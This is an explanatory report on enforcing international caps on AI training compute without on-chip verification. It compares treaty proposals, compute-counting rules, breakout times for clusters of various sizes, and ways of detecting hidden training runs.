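# Enforcing hard caps on AI training compute without hardware verification

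## What a training compute cap is and which caps have been proposed

A training compute cap is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed such caps since at least 2023, usually as the main provision of an international treaty, because they fear that models far more capable than today's could escape human control or help people make weapons of mass destruction. A legislator can write the rule in one line without testing any models. Enforcing it is hard because someone has to find undeclared training runs and check the declared ones.

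Many designs would enforce a cap partly through functions built into the chips, which would report or limit what each chip does. Such functions would take years to reach enough of the world's AI hardware. Until then, an enforcer must rely on developers' own reports, cloud and sales records, satellite images, electricity data, insiders and meters. Whether those sources are enough to enforce a cap depends a good deal on how high the cap is set.

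### Training, chips and the count of operations

A large language model is a neural network that uses a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn text into more text. Training sets the parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and a program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In post-training, developers train the network further on worked examples, human ratings or problems with checkable answers, so that it follows instructions and reasons through tasks. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

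All of this runs on AI chips, which are processors designed to do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Developers use fast connections to link thousands of these chips into a cluster, housed in a data centre.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip or cluster performs per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s at full speed, and one H100-equivalent is that much computing capacity from any chip.

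A short formula gives a good estimate of a model's training compute:

C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the repetitive arithmetic of training. For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and that costs about four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters on any one token; for those, N counts only the active part.)

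Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Chips rarely run at full speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16,000 H100s would need a little under ten weeks for this computation. Clark (2024) estimates in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the chip time for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 10 million dollars, and for one of 10^26 about 104 million, after adding 50 per cent for bugs and cluster failures.

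The formula covers the main training run. People disagree about whether a legal count should also include post-training, discarded attempts, or generating synthetic training data, and the answer can determine whether a model exceeds a cap.

### Why compute attracts regulators

Chips are harder to copy and easier to see than data and algorithms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five technical reasons to build oversight on compute. Compute is necessary for frontier models, and the amount behind them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because large-scale training occupies big physical installations. It is excludable, meaning that an authority can deny someone access to chips, which it cannot do with ideas. It is countable. Finally, its supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90 per cent of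 the most advanced AI chips.

Timing matters at least as much, because a developer can estimate a training run's compute accurately before it begins, and so is unlikely to cross a compute limit by accident. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, would prefer to limit capabilities directly. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain.

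Capability tests are also unreliable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that changing a test's wording can shift a model's score considerably, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not believe its own evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's observation that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that a test can only look for failures that somebody has thought of. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to a proposed US federal framework partly because there are no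 agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability.

Compute is an imperfect yardstick because it measures an input. Anthony Aguirre, who proposes a cap himself, concedes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) that compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. The link between compute and capability rests on "scaling laws", regularities observed in past models that assume fixed algorithms and data, but both change. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. At a threefold rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in about two years. A fixed cap therefore permits more capable models every year.

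Compute still seems to me a strong basis for a treaty limit, because two rival governments can agree on a count of operations far more easily than on what a test score means.

### Hard caps and reporting thresholds

A hard cap prohibits training above a set amount of compute. Most compute figures in law are instead reporting thresholds, above which training stays legal but brings duties such as notification, testing or security measures.

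The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as models "with systemic risk" and imposes extra obligations on their providers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used a 10^26 FLOP threshold, above which developers had to report to the government. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes the order's additional reporting duties for single data centres with fast internal networks and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. None of these rules forbids a training run because of its size.

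*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold can workably cover that many models because it would mean a lot of paperwork rather than a ban, but a cap at the same level would make every new one illegal.

An enforcer of a cap has to find a violation while the training is still running, preferably early, because once the forbidden model exists, someone can copy its parameters. A breach of a reporting duty can be found later by auditing past records, and the authority may still recover the missing information then.

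### The proposed caps

Scholefield and colleagues found that early treaty proposals would start regulating training at thresholds from 10^21 FLOP, in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25 FLOP, in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. Some proposals had several tiers, such as one by Tolga Bilge that would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

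Four proposals from 2025 are detailed enough to compare. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits they set and separates "strict" limits, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" limits, above which it needs a licence or monitoring.

MIRI has proposed the lowest cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be allowed under supervision. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the developer of such a run would hand over code, data and a compute estimate, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. The treaty's technical body could pause it. People could keep using existing models, including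 those trained above the cap.

MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP mostly because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right move is to brake. It also set the number low because current models may already be near some dangerous capabilities, and because algorithms will improve during the one or two years it imagines before a treaty takes effect. The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by mistake. MIRI admits that higher thresholds would be easier to monitor, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000, but it gave this argument little weight.

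Al Ramiah and colleagues argue more for the metric than for a particular number. They mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of the initial ceilings that regulatory proposals cite, and want an expert panel to revise the limit as algorithms improve. Their wording leaves it unclear whether the limit is a hard cap. Crossing such a figure would "trigger higher scrutiny", which describes a reporting threshold, but the paper's stated aim is to prevent training runs beyond a critical amount of compute. Koopmanschap, who co-wrote both papers, lists the proposal among the strict limits.

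The remaining two proposals put the cap at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's level. Aguirre chose that figure because it was more compute than any AI system had been trained with at the time of writing, and he accepts that a better understanding of how capability scales might justify a larger or smaller one. He wants the cap to prevent runaway superintelligence. He says that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, would probably not stop human-level AI powerful enough to disrupt society, and he leaves that problem to liability law and licensing. An example in the appendixes of *Keep the Future Human* starts with a US order to stop all runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, followed by compulsory registration of runs above 10^25 FLOP.

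*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It combines the 10^27 FLOP cap with a strict limit of 10^19 FLOP/s on processing speed. A cluster running continuously at that speed would need more than three years to reach the cap. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a US policy brief from ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, would require licences at much lower thresholds. Developers would need a licence for training from 10^25 FLOP, and data centres would need a separate one from 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100-equivalents.

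| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Supervision or licensing from | Limits on speed | H100-equivalents that reach the cap in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring of clusters from 16 H100-equivalents | about 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No separate level | No fixed limit | about 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^19 FLOP/s; licence from 10^17 | about 290,000 |
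| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Running a model faster than 10^20 FLOP/s prohibited; reporting from 10^18 | about 290,000 |

The last column is based on chips running at 40 per cent of full speed and leaves out the proposals' own speed limits. It shows that an enforcer of MIRI's cap must worry about clusters a thousandth the size of those that matter under Aguirre's. A low cap leaves a wider margin against dangerous models but is much harder to police.

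Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times as much training compute as MIRI's limit would allow, and nearly four times as much as Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow. Scher and colleagues place their cap slightly below two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so a developer could not legally train either one again. The research group Epoch AI put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of the 10^27 caps. If compute kept doubling every six months, the largest runs passed 10^27 in the first half of 2026. Leading developers seldom publish the figures needed to check this extrapolation, but some models probably now exceed the cap that Aguirre meant to set above every existing model.

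The blog essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a newer proposal, Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China would impose a common compute ceiling and let permitted capabilities rise gradually, and developers would enter the size of their training runs in a public database. A ban on building new data centres, another idea in American politics, would slow the growth of total capacity but is not a compute cap, because the owner of an existing cluster could still train a model of any size. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose the ban partly for that reason and want a prohibition on superintelligence itself.

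### What "without hardware verification" means

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its board that reports, proves or limits how the chip is used. Enforcement without hardware verification does not rely on any such function. The enforcer may still count chips, read sales ledgers and electricity bills, question employees and send inspectors into a data centre.

Off-chip sensors are an intermediate case because they are hardware that an enforcer has to trust, but they need no new chip design. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors that technicians could add to existing data centres. These devices measure how much energy the chips draw and how much data passes between them, but they cannot verify the computation itself.

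The distinction matters because all four proposals rely at least partly on the chip itself. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on firmware that stops a chip from running without a current licence, Scher and colleagues use several on-chip checks and limits, and Miotti and Aguirre each use remote off-switches. Experts disagree about how soon such functions could be ready. Aguirre believes current chips already have what a first version needs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

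## Which computation counts toward a cap

A law that caps training compute at 10^24 FLOP needs to define which computation counts, because the same model can be under or over the cap depending on the definition. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^23 for post-training, and 3 × 10^23 to generate synthetic training data with a second model. Pre-training alone is under the cap, but including post-training brings the total to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and including the synthetic data as well brings it to 1.4 × 10^24.

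Each of the three totals has had support. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued for leaving out post-training because scaling laws describe only the effect of pre-training compute and fine-tuning was then a small share of the total. They also argued that the count would never be final, since other companies often fine-tune a model after its release. President Biden's executive order counted pre-training and post-training compute but not the compute used to generate synthetic data, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. The European Union counts all three, but leaves out compute used to generate synthetic data that is public.

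The EU has the most detailed official method for counting compute, set out in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which the trade news site PPC Land (2025) has reproduced in full. The Commission says developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and it lists exceptions.

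The method for counting compute appears unchanged since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026, lists no change to it. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is less settled. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) includes a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for this year. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

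### The hard cases

Post-training has become much harder to leave out of the count since 2024, mainly because of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts can take far more compute than adjusting the parameters. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move in its practice games and about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of that computation.

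*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), proposes counting both computation that updates the final model's parameters and computation that produces training inputs which depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's search falls into the second category. Heim is an author of both this study and the paper with Koessler that has the same main title, and the change of position between them shows how quickly training practice moved. DeepSeek spent roughly 20 per cent of R1's training compute on post-training, a shift that Erben and colleagues say they would probably not have anticipated a year earlier.

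They would also excuse developers from tracking in detail any operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks. That saves paperwork under a reporting rule, but under a cap those operations could determine whether a developer exceeds the limit. In the opening example, post-training is 18 per cent of the 1.1 × 10^24 total, and it is what takes the developer over the limit.

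The Commission and its own experts disagree about synthetic data. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, but need not count the compute for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Erben and colleagues would exclude all synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They compare it to text written by people and do not want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, although phi-4 is an extreme case. A cap would probably need to count the compute for any data that the developer generated itself, even if the data later became public.

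Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The Commission does not add the teacher's training to the student's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting teacher models, and cites an earlier Commission draft in support. Leaving out the teacher matters more under a cap than under a reporting threshold, because most proposed caps would leave larger, older models in use, and developers could distil these into new models below the limit. Counting the teacher's training would make every student of an above-cap model illegal, however small the student. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues offers another safeguard. It would restrict runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list, and its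 technical body could leave distillation off that list.

Developers can also average the parameters of several models, or join models as components of a larger one. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined parameters. Erben and colleagues do much the same for averaged models, counting the training of any shared ancestor only once, but for joined components they would count only the component with the most training compute. They acknowledge that developers could exploit this. A cap would be safer if it counted the total training compute of all the components.

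People also disagree about whether to count abandoned runs. The Commission leaves out failed experiments on the grounds that they improve the final model only through what humans learn from them. In *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also leaves out recomputation, in which a developer saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* objects that such exclusions would let developers game the count.

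The last difficulty is precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Chips can use 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits usually doubles the operations per second. Models trained with the same number of operations are about equally capable whichever format the developer used, so the Commission counts every operation equally. Scher and colleagues convert the total into 16-bit equivalents, then use the higher of that figure and the raw total, so a developer can't shrink the count by treating two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation. Under either rule, a cluster working in 8 bits can reach a cap in about half the time it would take in 16 bits.

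### Two ways to measure the total

Once the law has settled what to count, a developer can calculate the total from the model's architecture or from the chips.

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass. For most language models this reduces to C = 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The formula leaves out part of the computation that relates each word to the others in a text, which grows with the text's length. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives a total only about 6 per cent higher. The gap would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts. A bigger problem for an enforcer is that many companies keep N and D secret.

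The hardware-based method uses the following formula:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. In one of the guidelines' worked examples, a developer trained a model for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, this comes to roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. But utilisation in language model training typically ranges from 20 to 60 per cent, so an estimate based only on the chip-hours could fall anywhere between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Uncertainty about numerical precision widens the range further. When chips handle several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the one with the fewest bits, which gives the highest total.

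Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which would typically be within a factor of 1.2 of each. A large gap between the two figures would be a reason to investigate.

The Commission lets developers estimate compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. This does little harm in a reporting regime, since a developer near the threshold can notify the authorities. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, however, a reported total between about 0.77 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^24 could mean a true figure on either side of the limit. All three totals in the opening example fall in this range. A cap therefore needs a stricter margin, or a rule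 that developers must keep the top of their error range below the limit.

The counting rule also affects how much an outsider can verify. Records of chip use cover everything the chips did, but do not by themselves distinguish the final model's training from an abandoned experiment or the training of a model that scores another's answers. Each exclusion therefore makes the enforcer rely more on the developer's own account. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding specific techniques partly for this reason, although their own scheme has several exclusions. The easiest rule to enforce would presume that all computation on a cluster counts unless the developer shows otherwise, but it would also restrict research the most.

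### Further training of older models

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Developers have published the parameters of many of them, so anyone with a copy can train them further. If a treaty capped training at 10^24 FLOP and counted a model's original training toward the cap, even an hour of fine-tuning one of these models would be illegal. If the treaty counted only new training, a developer could add almost 10^24 FLOP to a model that was already far above the cap.

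MIRI's draft avoids both results with a separate limit. It counts all further training of pre-treaty models as post-training and prohibits post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues reason that governments can stop people from making large modifications to models whose parameters are already public, even though they cannot stop people from using those models.

The limit would stop the kind of post-training that has recently produced large gains, while allowing adjustments that use little compute. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 405B from Llama 3.1 405B. One stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, used only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, 200 times below the limit. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B on worked examples used 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have been illegal. The reinforcement learning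 behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent, would also have been illegal. Epoch AI estimates that it used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues say they intend the limit for models that predate the treaty, but their draft's definition covers any training that follows pre-training. The developer in the opening example would therefore violate the limit with 2 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training, even if the main cap counted only pre-training. The limit also applies to each run separately, so a final treaty should state that successive runs on the same model count together.

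The EU has a much looser rule for modified models. A company that trains someone else's model further takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, and the model is one with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, which is 33 times MIRI's limit.

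### Compute as a proxy for danger

Even an exact count of training compute would be only a proxy for a model's capability. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between the two is becoming less predictable, since smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that a focus on training compute leaves out the effects of data quality and better optimisation. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that limits on training compute become somewhat less effective if developers get more of a model's ability from inference, the computation done when the model is used.

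Evidence for the objection has grown. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. OpenAI probably built o1-high from GPT-4o by adding reasoning training and letting the model think for longer. In Epoch AI's comparison of the two, the score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the added training used less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Tools such as web search and coding environments improve results further without extra training.

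Heim and Koessler reply that compute should serve as a first filter, which only has to pick out the models worth examining. A developer that crosses the threshold has to notify the regulator, which then looks more closely, and what it finds determines which safeguards the model needs. Erben and colleagues answer Hooker similarly, and add that the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold.

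The reply is weaker for a prohibition because a filter is useful only if a second stage follows it. When a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money, and testing can show that the model needs no special treatment. Under a cap, nobody trains the model, so nobody can test it. A dangerous model below the cap is a worse problem, since its developer has obeyed the law. MIRI's draft restores part of the second stage by providing for supervision of runs below the cap and by letting the technical body exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

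MIRI's precautionary argument is a better defence of a cap. If the limit is low enough, most of its mistakes will be bans on harmless models, which someone who fears human extinction may accept. The argument suits a cap of 10^24 FLOP much better than the 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* propose. Under the higher cap, a developer could legally use 100 times DeepSeek-R1's entire training compute for reasoning training alone.

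## What an enforcer has to find out, and how soon

To enforce a hard cap, a government or treaty body must be able to detect almost any training run heading past the limit and stop it in time. Arms control specialists call the detection "verification". In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) say that verification should ideally give warnings that are "early", arriving before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and "reliable", meaning that a violation is very likely to be detected. They leave the response to later research, but a warning has to come early enough to leave time for one.

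### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break the rule must be supervised. They divide the work into three tasks and sort the policies from eight proposals by task. Four of the proposals are the treaty plans compared earlier, which include compute limits. The other four deal only with verification methods. One of them, a study by Baker and colleagues, arranges these methods in six layers.

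| Task | The enforcer succeeds when | Types of policy proposed | Most common policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored chips from breaking the rule | no monitored facility exceeds the cap | 15 | on-site inspectors (7 of 8 proposals) |
| Keep new chips from reaching unmonitored hands | every new chip goes to a monitored facility | 11 | chip location registry (7 of 8) |
| Find hidden capacity | no unknown facility could exceed the cap | 8 | satellite surveillance (6 of 8) |

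The proposals for monitored chips include inspectors, cameras, power and network meters, approval before a run starts, and partial reruns of declared training to check whether the results match. They also include off-switches and firmware licences, which depend on functions in the chip. For new chips, the proposals are export controls, production limits, factory inspections, and tracking from the factory to the data centre. For hidden capacity, they are satellite and aerial surveillance, electricity monitoring, other technical intelligence, whistleblower protection, interviews, and monitoring of where AI researchers work.

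Finding hidden capacity gets the least attention, yet Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it is the first task to fail as the cap falls. The plans by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre contain none of the policies for it, and Miotti and colleagues rely only on physical surveillance and electricity data. An enforcer that loses confidence in a monitored data centre can cut its power, and one that loses track of new chips can halt production, because only a few companies make the essential parts. It has no similar option for a site it doesn't know about. Small sites also look more like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might reveal them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that detection becomes doubtful once a site is as small as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of the paper, concludes that this threshold determines how small a training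 run an agreement can control.

The other two tasks are harder than this comparison suggests. Shutting down a data centre stops all its lawful work, so a government would rarely want to do it on suspicion alone. The tasks also depend on each other. If no new chips escaped supervision, the enforcer would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. At present, many do escape. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025.

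### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a given cluster needs to exceed the cap once it starts training. It follows from the hardware-based formula for training compute:

breakout time = cap ÷ (the cluster's full speed × utilisation)

Scher and colleagues calculated how long H100s would take to reach their cap of 10^24 FLOP, assuming the chips run at full speed with 16-bit numbers. The table below also gives the times at 40 per cent utilisation and for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which takes a thousand times as long to reach.

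| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP, full speed | 10^24 FLOP, 40% | 10^27 FLOP, full speed | 10^27 FLOP, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 7 hours | 117 days | 292 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 2.9 days | 3.2 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 29 days | 32 years | 80 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 292 days | 320 years | 800 years |
| 16 | 730 days | 5 years | 2,000 years | 5,000 years |

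At 40 per cent utilisation, every run takes two and a half times as long as in the full-speed column. An enforcer should not count on the extra time, though, because an H100 working with 8-bit numbers can match that column at only 50 per cent utilisation.

Scher and colleagues use these times to set a staged schedule for registering existing clusters. Governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest above 16 within two years. Each deadline falls just before a cluster at the bottom of its size band could reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed. Larger clusters in a band could reach it much sooner, and one of 100,000 could perform eight times the cap on the first day. The draft treaty's article on registration instead sets a single deadline of 120 days. That is stricter for the smallest clusters,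 but it would give an unregistered cluster of 1,000 enough time to perform ten times the cap.

Breakout time also shows which kinds of monitoring are fast enough. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power-meter test that catches most hidden training runs at a declared site within a day. That is fast enough for a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents under either cap, but too slow for a cluster of 100,000 under the lower one. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a cluster of 100,000 started training when they landed and ran at 40 per cent utilisation, it would pass 10^24 FLOP five hours before that deadline. Under a cap that low, the largest sites would need either permanent inspectors or monitoring equipment that cuts the power automatically.

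Even a small share of missing chips could support a large training run. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the US and Chinese governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips under its Plan A scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so about 300,000 would still be missing. If each matched an H100 and one owner ran them all as a single cluster at 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP in under two and a half hours and 10^27 in about 97 days. One owner is unlikely to hold them all, so a real cluster would probably take longer.

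Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that letting AI chips exist at all makes breakout too quick. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. MIRI's draft allows the chips to remain so that people can keep using existing models, but requires them to be gathered in declared facilities, where other states can monitor them and disable them if necessary.

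### Combining weak signals

No single source of evidence will reveal every hidden cluster, so most designs combine several. Wasil and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others.

Suppose an enforcer has four signals, such as satellite images, electricity records, sales records and whistleblowers, and each has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a given violator. If the signals are independent, the chance that all four miss is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 per cent, so the enforcer would catch 76 per cent of violators.

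The result is much worse if the signals all miss the same violators. Suppose that half of all violators run sites too small for any of the four signals to detect, and that each signal catches 60 per cent of the other half. Each signal still catches 30 per cent of violators overall, but the four together catch only 49 per cent. Adding more signals of the same kind could not raise that above 50 per cent.

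Satellites, aircraft and electricity monitoring all detect large buildings with unusual cooling or power use, so they all become less effective as sites get smaller. Sales records depend much less on building size, since a chip leaves the same invoice wherever it ends up. An enforcer that already has good satellite coverage would therefore probably gain more from better sales records than from aerial surveillance.

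MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that locating existing chips, rewarding whistleblowers and carrying out challenge inspections would together very likely expose a large secret operation. The argument is reasonable, but the post gives no detection rate for any of the three methods, and nobody has tested them together.

### False alarms

A signal that flags violators will also flag some innocent sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about enough for 100 H100-equivalents. Suppose an enforcer screens 10,000 sites, ten of which hide a forbidden cluster, and each of the four independent signals catches 30 per cent of violators but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites.

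If the enforcer inspects every site that at least one signal flags, it will find seven or eight of the ten violators, but it will also inspect about 390 innocent sites. If it waits until two signals flag a site, it will inspect about six innocent sites but find only three or four violators.

A government can manage to inspect a few hundred buildings at home. Between rival states, each inspection is a diplomatic demand, and the next step may be much more serious. MIRI's draft starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and allows states to go as far as disrupting the project. Taking such steps after misreading the evidence could wreck the treaty, but a government that waits for certainty may act only after the breakout time has passed.

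Much may depend on the standard of proof. A comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* research agenda quotes the project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". American officials might by then have plenty of suggestive evidence, but that does not count as detection in this estimate. Challenge inspections are valuable because they can turn a suspicion into a clear finding before anyone has to decide on sanctions.

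### Policing companies and checking rival states

A state that enforces a cap on its own companies can compel them to cooperate. It can require every owner of a cluster to register it, subpoena sales records, question technicians under oath and search a building with a warrant. Scher and colleagues add undercover operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of illegal chips.

These powers don't reassure a rival state, because the government that holds them may be the one hiding the cluster. Other states must rely on what they can observe from outside, what insiders tell them, and whatever access the treaty gives them. MIRI rates whistleblowers as only somewhat useful to domestic authorities but very useful to foreign ones, who have few other ways of learning about a secret state project. Undercover operations are ruled out, since running them on another country's territory would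 violate its sovereignty. We largely don't know how well these methods would work. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Nuclear verification has a similar division between two models, which Panda (2026) says writers on AI often conflate (*Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon). Under the first, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear programmes within a country are not diverting material for weapons. Under the second, states check each other's compliance with limits negotiated in arms control treaties, sometimes through intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance. A cap on training compute would need both, because private companies own most of the chips but the most dangerous violator could be a government. Panda adds that politics has obstructed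 nuclear verification more than technology has, and expects the same for AI.

### How much proof is enough

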